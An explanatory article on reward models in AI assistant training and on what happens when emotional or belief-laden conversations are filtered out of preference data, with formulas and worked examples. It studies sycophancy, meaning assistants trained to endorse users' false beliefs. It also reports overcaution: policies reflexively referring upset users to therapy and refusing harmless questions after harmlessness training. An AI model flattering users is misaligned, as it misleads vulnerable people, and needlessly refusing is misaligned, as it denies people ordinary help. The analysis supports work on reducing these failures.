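# Reward models and the conversation types filtered out of their training data

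## How a reward model is trained and where filtering leaves a gap

A reward model is a program that reads a conversation and a candidate answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers of AI assistants build one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually pick the better of two. The reward model is trained on many thousands of these choices to score new answers. The assistant that those scores train or steer is called the policy.

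The policy has already had a good deal of training before preference alignment begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, describe the sequence that most developers now follow. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate curated example answers. Preference alignment then uses human or AI judgments about which answers are better. Some developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The problem examined here starts at the preference stage, when a developer deletes one kind of conversation from the data.

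### From a conversation to a label

For example, a user might tell an assistant that their best friend has not replied to messages for two weeks, and that this proves the friend has betrayed them. The assistant produces two answers. In the validating answer, it says that the hurt makes sense, that real friends do not go quiet, and that it is time to cut this one off. In the questioning answer, it also acknowledges the hurt, then points out that people go silent for many reasons and suggests asking the friend what happened. A rater picks one of the two. The conversation, the answers and the rater's choice make a preference pair.

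Developers differ in who picks the better reply. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of the method from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. Other developers collect choices from users of a released product or have another AI model judge the replies.

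In the crowdworker arrangement, the person who wrote the message also grades the answers. In the example, the user would be grading responses to their own suspicion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, lists whether someone else should do the labeling, to avoid rewarding flattery, as an open question. This is difficult in practice because a long conversation has to continue in real time, and a second person slows it down.

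A label carries limited information. Bai and colleagues let raters state how strongly they preferred an answer, then discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. They told crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, not necessarily good, so if both answers had endorsed the betrayal theory, one of them would still have been chosen.

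### From labels to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats the probability that answer A beats answer B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. Suppose that partway through training the reward model scores the validating answer at 1.2 and the questioning answer at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose the validating answer 69% of the time.

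Training compares this prediction with the rater's actual choice. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the rater chose the validating answer, the loss is about 0.37, and training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the rater chose the questioning answer, the loss is about 1.17, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as hard. The same parameters produce the scores for every conversation, so each correction also shifts scores for other answers, including ones that no rater compared.

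Lambert explains that developers build a reward model by taking an existing language model and attaching a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into one number. Industrial systems still use this design. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained with the Bradley-Terry objective in one pass over human preference pairs. Longer training did not improve the model.

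The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer in the friend conversation leaves each prediction unchanged. From a preference pair, the reward model therefore learns only which answer should score higher and by how much. The reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers to the same prompt. A positive gap means that the reward model scores agreement higher on average. If a developer deletes the friend conversation and everything like it, no remaining comparison sets that gap directly. The reward model will still score both kinds of answer, but those scores will depend on what it learned from other subjects.

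### What the scores are for

The main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the setup of Bai and colleagues the total reward was

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}$$

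where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the initial policy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used a value of 0.001, which they thought had very little effect during most of training. With so loose a leash, a positive reward gap on conversations like the friend example would push the policy toward validation with not much holding it back.

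Reward models can also be used after release for best-of-N selection, in which the system draws N answers from the policy, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Bai and colleagues most often drew 16 answers when they used this method to collect data. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each query. Rejection sampling, a related method, also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers.

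Direct preference optimization (DPO) appears to avoid the whole issue, because it trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. The appearance is misleading. As Lambert stresses, DPO still fits a reward, only an implicit one:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(A) = \beta \left[ \log p_{\text{after}}(A) - \log p_{\text{before}}(A) \right]$$

Here $p_{\text{after}}(A)$ is the probability that the policy trained with DPO gives answer A to the prompt, $p_{\text{before}}(A)$ is the same probability under the model before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer has a high implicit reward if DPO has made it more likely. DPO puts these rewards into the same Bradley-Terry formula, so a missing conversation type leaves the same gap.

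DPO may handle conversation types missing from the training data even worse than an explicit reward model does. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same preference data and tested how well each told preferred answers from rejected ones. The explicit model beat DPO in 52% of comparisons on data like the training set and in more than 90% on data from other sources, where the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and were tested on general chat, web questions and summaries, so the size of the difference could be quite different for emotional conversations.

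### Why delete a conversation at all

The motive is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user who needs correction or qualification. Researchers define its scope differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) limits its formal definition to endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) includes inappropriate agreement of any kind, and sorts users' claims by whether they are valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, grounded in religion or values, or impossible to verify from outside.

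The broader definition fits the friend example better. Only the friend knows whether there was a betrayal, so an evaluator cannot mark the user's belief as false. But the user has no support for inferring that the silence *proves* betrayal. The user also says the silence hurts, which is a personal experience, and acknowledging it is ordinary decency. The validating answer is sycophantic because it endorses the inference, not because it is warm. A rater who does not separate the warmth from the endorsement will easily reward both.

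This mistake is more likely in two overlapping kinds of conversation. In an emotionally sensitive conversation, the user is distressed or vulnerable, or is describing something painful, so the manner of the answer matters as well as its content. In a belief-laden conversation, the user conveys a stance that the answer could endorse or question. Shapira and colleagues include beliefs that show only in the framing of a question or that build up over several turns. The friend conversation is of both kinds.

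A developer who looks at the labels on such conversations may well decide that they do more harm than good. Lambert observes that biases like sycophancy often fall outside the criteria developers think to give their raters, which makes them hard to fix by adding a line to the instructions. Deleting the conversations is easier. Developers may also remove conversations to protect privacy. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* describes automated processes to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" in the user chats it trains on, and a filter built to protect personal information could remove some emotional conversations even if nobody was thinking about sycophancy. Outsiders will find it hard to establish how often developers delete conversations for either reason. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and knows of no open model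 released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Three places where a conversation can be missing

A type of conversation filtered out of the reward model's training data can still appear among the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and it will appear in deployment, because people talk to assistants about their disputes and convictions. The consequences depend on which of these stages the filter covers.

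| What the developer filters | Reward-model data | Reinforcement learning prompts | Deployed use | Where the gap falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Present | Present | Present | No gap, but the labels may reward agreement |
| Reward-model data only | Absent | Present | Present | In training: the policy learns from scores that are extrapolation |
| Reward-model data and reinforcement learning prompts | Absent | Absent | Present | After release: the policy answers conversations that preference training never covered |

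Filtering only the reward-model data creates the greatest mismatch. The policy writes answers to the friend conversation, the reward model scores them without having been trained on any comparison of that type, and the learning algorithm treats those scores like any others. The conversation is out of distribution for the reward model, meaning unlike the data it was trained on. Lin and colleagues call this kind prompt shift, where the prompts are new, and distinguish it from response shift, where the prompts are familiar but the answers come from a different source.

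Filtering the prompts as well keeps the reward model from training the policy on these conversations, whether its scores would have helped or hurt. The policy's answer to the user about the silent friend then depends on pre-training, SFT, and habits carried over from preference training on other topics. If the product also uses best-of-N selection, the reward model still scores responses in the filtered conversation type when real users talk to the product.

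A developer who filters a conversation type out of the preference data may, without intending to, either remove it from the reinforcement learning prompts too or leave it there. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 of their prompts straight from the preference data, so any type deleted from that data would also have been missing from those prompts. They added 369,000 prompts written by a language model that was shown about ten human examples at a time. The deleted type could have reappeared in this larger set unless someone applied the same filter to it. In DPO, the training prompts come from the preference pairs, so deleting a type from the pairs removes it from the prompts as well.

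The extrapolated scores are not necessarily wrong. Bai and colleagues trusted their scores to match human preferences "at least on-distribution with the training set", and they report mixed results beyond it. Their reward model scored a polished, subtly inaccurate explanation of US elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance, possibly because people had written both answers and the training data contained only machine-written ones. But it gave lower scores to harmful chatbot replies in an outside dataset that probably differed considerably from its training data.

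Preference training on sensitive topics can fail in ways other than sycophancy. At an earlier stage of the same project, many of the policies told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much harmlessness training, on data that showed the policy what to avoid but gave no examples of a thoughtful reply. No filter was involved, but an assistant that responds to the friend conversation with a stock referral also fails the user.

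### Remove, keep or relabel

A developer who distrusts the labels on these conversations can remove the conversations from the training data. No rater's bias on the friend conversation then enters the reward model directly, but the model has to extrapolate the reward gap there from other data. The developer can also keep the conversations as labeled, which gives the reward model real comparisons to learn from, including those in which a rater rewarded the betrayal theory for sounding supportive.

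Targeted relabeling keeps the conversations and replaces their labels with judgments made under better instructions or by better-qualified raters. For the friend conversation, the instructions might ask whether an answer treats the friend's silence as proof of anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes detailed guides that could help such raters. They cover the properties of sensitive conversations and ideal and undesired replies, and outside mental health experts reviewed the company's definitions. Relabeling costs far more than filtering, and it can overcorrect by rewarding answers that challenge valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate failure, inappropriate pushback. Some users with a silent friend have been betrayed and have messages that show it, so a relabeled dataset needs pairs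 in which the preferred answer agrees with them.

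## Theory: what the reward model does without data, and how training amplifies it

Fairly simple mathematics shows where a reward model's scores for removed conversations come from and how far they can move the policy.

### What the loss leaves open

The training loss has one term for each preference pair:

$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a conversation, $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Deleting a conversation removes its term from the sum, so two reward models can have the same loss even though one rewards agreement about the silent friend and the other penalizes it.

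Training on the retained data still moves the scores in deleted conversations, because all scores come from the same parameters. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyzed a simplified version in which the score is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(x, y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

The features $\phi$ come from the pretrained language model, and the analysis assumes that training changes only the weights $\theta$, though in practice it usually changes the features too. They proved that the error in the weights shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. But their measure of error counts only directions in which the compared answers differed. If the two answers in every pair differed only in length, a million pairs would determine the weight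 on length and provide no information about any other weight.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a reward model has only two features, each equal to 1 or 0:

$$r = a \cdot (\text{agrees with the user}) + b \cdot (\text{accurate})$$

The developer has removed the emotional conversations, and in the remaining ones the users happen to be right. An answer that agrees with the user is therefore also accurate and scores $a + b$, while the competing answer neither agrees nor is accurate and scores 0. If raters choose the better answer 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives $a + b = 2$, but the data do not determine how much of that total is $a$ and how much is $b$.

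In one of the removed conversations, a frightened user wrongly believes that a single panic attack has permanently damaged their heart. An agreeing answer scores $a$, and a correcting answer scores $b$. The reward gap, $a - b$, could be, for example, +0.8, 0 or −0.8 without changing the training loss.

If the developer had kept these conversations, the labels would have determined the gap. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or +0.41. If the developer relabels the conversations and the new raters prefer the correcting answer 80% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39.

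Suppose also that the policy agrees with such users 30% of the time before reinforcement learning (odds of 3 to 7), and that training multiplies those odds by $e^{\text{gap}}$.

| Developer's choice | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by | Policy agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, and the model happens to weight agreement more ($a = 1.4$, $b = 0.6$) | +0.8 | 2.23 | 49% |
| Remove, and the weights happen to be equal | 0 | 1 | 30% |
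| Remove, and the model happens to weight accuracy more ($a = 0.6$, $b = 1.4$) | −0.8 | 0.45 | 16% |
| Keep the original labels | +0.41 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Relabel | −1.39 | 0.25 | 10% |

Removing the conversations can therefore be better or worse than keeping them. It is better if $a$ ends up below about 1.2, which the developer cannot check from the training loss. Relabeling does better than all three removal cases here, but only because the example assumes that the new raters are good. Relabeling does not make the reward model biased against users who are right, because the retained data still keep $a + b$ at 2.

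### What fills the gap

In this example, the initial difference between $a$ and $b$ determines which of the three removal cases occurs. The two answers in every retained pair differ by the same amount on both features, so each training step changes $a$ and $b$ equally and leaves their difference unchanged. The gap on the removed conversations is therefore the same as in the model the developer started with.

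The result also depends on how strongly the pretrained model represents each feature. If both weights start at zero, training ends close to the +0.8 case when agreement is represented about one and a half times as strongly as accuracy, and close to −0.8 when accuracy is stronger by the same factor. Agreement is plausibly easier for a language model to represent, because it is visible in the text of the conversation, while judging accuracy takes knowledge of the world. This is a guess, and it may be less true of larger models.

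Experimental evidence suggests that a reward model keeps some biases of the language model it is trained from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two language models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on the same preference data with the same settings. They then used the reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained models' word probabilities already differed in the same way.

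With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early in training, leveled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs on another dataset, Christian and colleagues found that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. The experiment used one-word answers about values, which are very different from a reply to a frightened user, and it did not measure sycophancy. Still, if tens of thousands of preference pairs could not erase the influence of pretraining, that influence is likely to be at least as strong where there are no pairs.

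Other retained conversations can also supply the missing information. The example assumed that users in the retained data are always right, but in real data some of them are wrong about history or code. Pairs from those conversations compare an agreeing answer with an accurate one, so they provide information about $a - b$. If the model represents agreement with a frightened user in the same way as agreement with a mistaken programmer, what it learns from the programmer's conversation also applies to the frightened user's. It may not apply if emotional conversations bring in further features, such as warmth, that are rewarded in the retained data and that agreeing answers tend to have.

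An imperfect filter could remove nearly all of the emotional conversations and still leave nearly all of the bias. Suppose it misses 1,000 of them, with their original labels. In the two-feature model, only those pairs affect $a - b$, so a fully trained reward model would fit them and reach a gap of +0.41, give or take about 0.13. A real reward model might not learn so much from so few pairs, because it is usually trained for only one or two passes over its data.

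### From a reward gap to a more agreeable policy

The rule for multiplying odds comes from the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, who worked out how optimizing a policy against a given reward changes its behavior. They start from a standard result. If training runs to its ideal end point, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for drifting from the starting policy, the final policy is

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

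In words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that does not. Their first theorem gives the change in the agreement rate:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{\operatorname{E}\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right]}$$

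The covariance and the average are both over answers from the starting policy. When agreeing answers tend to have larger weights $e^{r/\lambda}$ than the others, the covariance is positive and training makes the policy more sycophantic on that prompt. Increases on some prompts can offset decreases on others, so overall sycophancy across a set of prompts can change little even when it changes in individual conversations.

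Because $A$ takes only two values, the formula simplifies. Write $p$ for the share of the starting policy's answers that agree, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over agreeing and correcting answers:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. If all agreeing answers share one score, all correcting answers share another, and $\lambda$ is 1, the multiplier is $e^{\text{gap}}$, as in the table.

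The proof does not depend on how the reward model arrived at its scores, so the theorem applies to the panic-attack conversation whether the score gap came from careful raters, careless raters or extrapolation.

#### The starting policy

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. A gap of +0.8 raises a policy's agreement rate from 30% to 49%, but from 1% to only 2.2%. Shapira and colleagues observe that, for this reason, a policy confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is nearly immune. A developer planning to remove conversations from the preference data could therefore limit the damage in advance with good SFT examples of how to answer them. This probably helps least with questions like the one about the silent friend, where no fact settles the matter and a policy may well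 give both kinds of answer.

#### The strength of optimization

When optimization is weak, meaning that $\lambda$ is large, the change is approximately

$$\text{change} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda} \times \text{reward gap}$$

Under weak optimization, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. This mean-gap condition is a good approximation even at $\lambda = 1$. For the kept conversations, it predicts a rise of 8.5 percentage points, and the exact figure is 9.1.

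Stronger optimization widens the differences between outcomes. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the kept conversations produce a policy that agrees 76% of the time, and the removal cases range from under 1% to 96%. At the value of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a reward gap of 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Real training stops far short of the ideal end point this calculation assumes, so the number is not a literal prediction, but it does mean that a developer cannot dismiss a gap because it is small.

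The average can also mislead under strong optimization, because $e^{r/\lambda}$ weights the highest scores very heavily. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which all agreeing answers score 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose one correcting answer in ten scores 3. The mean gap is then +0.7 in favor of agreement. A policy that starts out agreeing 30% of the time rises to 34% at $\lambda = 2$ but falls to 7% at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh everything else. Similarly, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even when the average favors correction. This is a particular concern for removed conversations, because no comparisons from them have lowered extreme scores during training.

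#### Best-of-N

For best-of-N selection, the corresponding theorem replaces the exponential weight with a rank:

$$\text{change} = N \operatorname{Cov}\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the fraction of the policy's answers to the prompt that score no higher than the given answer. The formula assumes that no two answers tie for the top score. It is otherwise exact for real systems, because it describes a sampling procedure rather than the end point of an idealized training run.

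Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it can amplify a bias more than training does. If every agreeing answer in the panic-attack conversation scores slightly above every correcting one, the system returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the $N$ draws agrees. If the policy agrees 30% of the time, this happens in 76% of cases for $N = 4$ and 99.7% for $N = 16$, whether the gap is +0.41 or +0.8. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which weakens the effect. Shapira and colleagues also found positive reward gaps in public reward models on a substantial minority of prompts.

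### Where the gap comes from when the data are kept

So far the reward gap has been a given. Shapira and colleagues also trace it back to the raters, using only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

$$B(x) = \operatorname{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

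If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' preferences correctly and the data are unlimited, the mean reward gap on a prompt equals $B(x)$. For the kept conversations in the example, the gap and $B(x)$ are both +0.41.

Because $B$ is an average of log-odds, it can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the correcting answers 60% of the time, and the other 10% endorse something so alarming that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons, but $B$ is −0.09 and the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average. An auditor who only counts wins could get the direction of the bias wrong.

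The equality between gap and bias also weakens when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit. Raters' preferences can be inconsistent in ways that no set of scores reproduces, and Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which $B$ is +0.32 and the learned gap is −0.07. They also prove a limit on the discrepancy:

$$\text{reward gap} \geq B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the reward model's predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $B = 0.41$, the gap is guaranteed to be positive if the average error is three percentage points, but not if it is four.

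#### What unlimited data leaves out

Shapira and colleagues state that their main simplification is to assume the reward model has unlimited comparisons and can represent any set of scores. This is reasonable for studying biased raters, but it rules out the problem that a filter creates, because no conversation is missing when every prompt has unlimited comparisons.

For a removed conversation, $B(x)$ still describes how raters would have chosen, but the reward model has no access to it. In all three removal cases in the table, the original raters' bias is +0.41, while the gap is +0.8, 0 or −0.8. The inequality above still holds because its proof does not require the prompt to be in the data, but training no longer keeps $\varepsilon$ small. The theory of amplification therefore applies fully to removed conversations, but the theory of where the gap comes from does not apply.

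Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may prefer the answer that feels more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also labels the answers, as in the crowdworker arrangement of Bai and colleagues. If they are right, a developer who relabeled the same conversations with different raters would reduce the gap even without better instructions, though this would do little about raters' preference for answers that feel supportive.

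### Guarantees that stop at the edge of the data

A separate line of theory asks how well training can work when the data cover only some of what the policy might do. The central concept is coverage. In *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), a starting policy covers another policy if the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}$$

stays below some constant $C$ for every answer $y$ and every prompt $x$ that the prompt distribution can produce. Global coverage requires this for all possible policies. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain distance of the starting one.

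Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage, while RLHF needs only local coverage as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. Their counterexample for DPO has three possible answers, and the starting policy produces only two of them. DPO can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly while slightly underestimating each, and the leftover probability goes to the third answer, which appears in no comparisons. RLHF avoids this because it samples answers from the policy during training and directly penalizes drift from the starting policy on those answers. When the coverage condition holds, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's average squared error on the data.

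All of this concerns new answers to familiar prompts. The theorems assume the same prompt distribution for the preference data, the policy's training and the final evaluation. If a developer filters only the reward-model data, the policy trains on prompts that the error $\varepsilon$ does not include. If the developer also filters the reinforcement learning prompts, the theorems apply to training but do not cover the conversations that users bring after release. No version of $C$ helps, because the ratio is infinite for a prompt that is absent from the data but present in use.

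Extrapolation can still succeed. In another example from the same paper, the features of three answers lie on a line and the best answer is missing from the data. DPO can learn to favor it, because the comparisons in the data point along the line toward it. The retained pairs give no such direction for the panic-attack conversation, because they differ in $a + b$ and the conversation depends on $a - b$.

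*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) uses meta-learning, which trains a reward model on many different tasks so that it can guide a policy on a new one. The method outperformed the baselines on 22 held-out datasets, four for writing text with a given sentiment and 18 for answering questions. But the paper's theorem is about how quickly the training algorithm converges, and does not bound errors on an unseen type of conversation. The method also needs example answers from the new type, though not preference labels, so a developer who has deleted all such conversations could not use it.

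### Pessimistic scores

Theorists usually address thin data with pessimism, which means lowering each answer's score in proportion to the score's uncertainty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why with a choice among several options. An option that appears only a few times in the data can look excellent by luck, and a system that picks the highest estimate will mistakenly choose it even when the data contain plenty of evidence for a good alternative.

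Zhu and colleagues proved that this can happen with preference data. They constructed a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that maximizes the ordinary reward estimate falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. Their pessimistic version collects all the weights $\theta$ that are consistent with the data and scores each answer by the worst case among them, relative to a reference $v$:

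$$r_{\text{pess}}(y) = \min_{\theta} \; \theta \cdot (\phi(y) - v)$$

In the same problem, this version's shortfall shrinks toward zero as comparisons accumulate. The guarantee requires good coverage of only the best policy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a broader shift in the field from requiring coverage of every policy to requiring coverage of one.

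Pessimism helps much less with a removed conversation, where the data don't cover the best answer. Suppose the data allow any $a$ from 0.6 to 1.4, with $b = 2 - a$. If the reference is an answer that neither agrees nor corrects, the agreeing and correcting answers tie, each with a worst case of 0.6. If the developer uses the correcting answer as the reference, it scores 0 and the agreeing answer scores −0.8. If the agreeing answer is the reference, these scores are reversed. The method therefore returns whichever default the developer chose, and the preference data don't affect the result. This may still be useful to a developer who is confident that correction is the safer default.

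Pessimism also has a drawback. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered options even when their true value might be high. A thoughtful reply to a frightened user could be one of those options. A stock referral to a therapist probably resembles many answers in the retained data, so its score could be more certain, and the policy could choose it for that reason.

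Practical versions have the same limit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give low scores, relative to a reference policy, to the answers that best-of-N selection would pick, while still fitting the preference data. On a standard summarization task, this raised the selected summaries' win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. But the fine-tuning draws its prompts from the preference dataset, so it never lowers an inflated score in a conversation that the developer removed. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies pessimism when selecting an answer, so it could act on any prompt a user brings. How well it would work there depends on whether the system can detect that its scores are unreliable.

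The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy is a mild form of pessimism, and Zhu and colleagues offer their analysis as a justification for it. The penalty needs no labels, so Song and colleagues add one to DPO and compute it on fresh answers from the policy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the summarization task, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the policy's drift. They took the prompts for the penalty from the preference dataset, but a developer could in principle use the removed conversations as unlabeled prompts, solely to hold the policy near its starting behavior. In the worked example, that would keep the agreement rate near 30%, which is better than keeping the original labels and worse than relabeling.

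To do better than the starting policy, a developer needs new information. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) notes that collecting preferences during training improves coverage but takes more computation. Zhu and colleagues point out that the most valuable comparisons are between answers whose difference the existing data cover worst. After filtering, these include pairs from the removed conversations in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. In the two-feature example, 100 such comparisons from raters who prefer correction 80% of the time would place the gap between about −1.9 and −0.9. A real reward model has thousands of features and would need more comparisons.

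## Experiments that leave a conversation type out of training

Theory does not settle whether a reward model will favor agreement or correction in conversations of a type removed from its training data. A direct test would train two reward models from the same language model, one with the emotional and belief-laden conversations and one without, and compare their scores on new conversations of that type. As of December 2026, no such experiment has turned up in the research literature. The closest experiments leave out other material, such as attempts to provoke the model, computer code or political statements. Their results differ widely, in ways that give some idea of when a gap in the data does harm.

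### Two types of conversation with opposite right answers

Bai and colleagues collected their preference data in two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the better reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the worse reply, so the other reply counted as preferred.

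They then trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data could not explain any difference. A model trained on only one type scored far below chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would have scored about 50%, which is chance, so these models had learned something that led them to prefer the wrong responses. Helpfulness data reward going along with a request, which is usually a mistake in the harmlessness data.

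Larger models lost less accuracy when the mixture was uneven. Their accuracy changed steeply near the two ends of the range of mixtures and was nearly flat in between, so the first few thousand comparisons of a missing type produced most of the gain. In a related test, Bai and colleagues kept the data fixed and gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that a large reward model may first identify the type of conversation and then apply the standard for that type. If so, size helps only when the data include at least some examples of each type from which to learn its standard.

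The flaw still appears in recent work with the same data. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mostly for harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, while a second reward model, not used in training, penalized them. This conflict did not arise on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was correct. A developer who tested the first reward model only on harmful prompts would have had no reason to suspect the flaw.

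Other missing subjects did much less damage. Bai and colleagues' preference data and reinforcement learning prompts contained very little code, yet RLHF made a 52-billion-parameter model that had already learned Python slightly better at programming. Small models got worse, and a good prompt without RLHF did slightly better than RLHF on the large model. Large reward models trained on a mixture of conversations and comparisons of article summaries judged both kinds as well as specialized models did. This suggests that a developer who keeps emotional conversations and labels them well need not expect worse scores on other subjects, but it does not show that a reward model can judge summaries without being trained on any.

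Leaving out a conversation type probably does the most harm when the right answers in that type conflict with what the remaining data teach the model to reward. Following instructions carefully is good in both chat and programming, so a reward model that learns to favor it in one can apply it to the other. But compliance is good in only one of the two crowdworker tasks, so a model trained on that task alone would wrongly favor compliance in the other.

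In emotional conversations, a reward model that has learned to favor going along with people will usually favor a suitable answer if the user is right or simply wants comfort, but it will favor the wrong answer if the user mistakenly believes that a panic attack has damaged their heart. The retained data did not determine the reward gap in the two-feature example, whereas in the crowdworker experiment they determined it wrongly. For emotional conversations, the retained data are unlikely to conflict so completely with the right answers, because ordinary chat data also include some corrections of mistaken users.

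### Training on one subject and testing on another

A developer who deletes conversations with untrustworthy labels relies on what the reward model learns from the trustworthy ones to carry over to the deleted types. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of generalization in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset. Their main reward model started from LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters that had not been trained as an assistant, and learned from about 650 examples at a time.

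When the training and test datasets differed only in subject, format or difficulty, the model often did well. After training on Python problems, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time (an appendix gives 90%). After training on easy pattern puzzles, it was 75% accurate on much harder ones.

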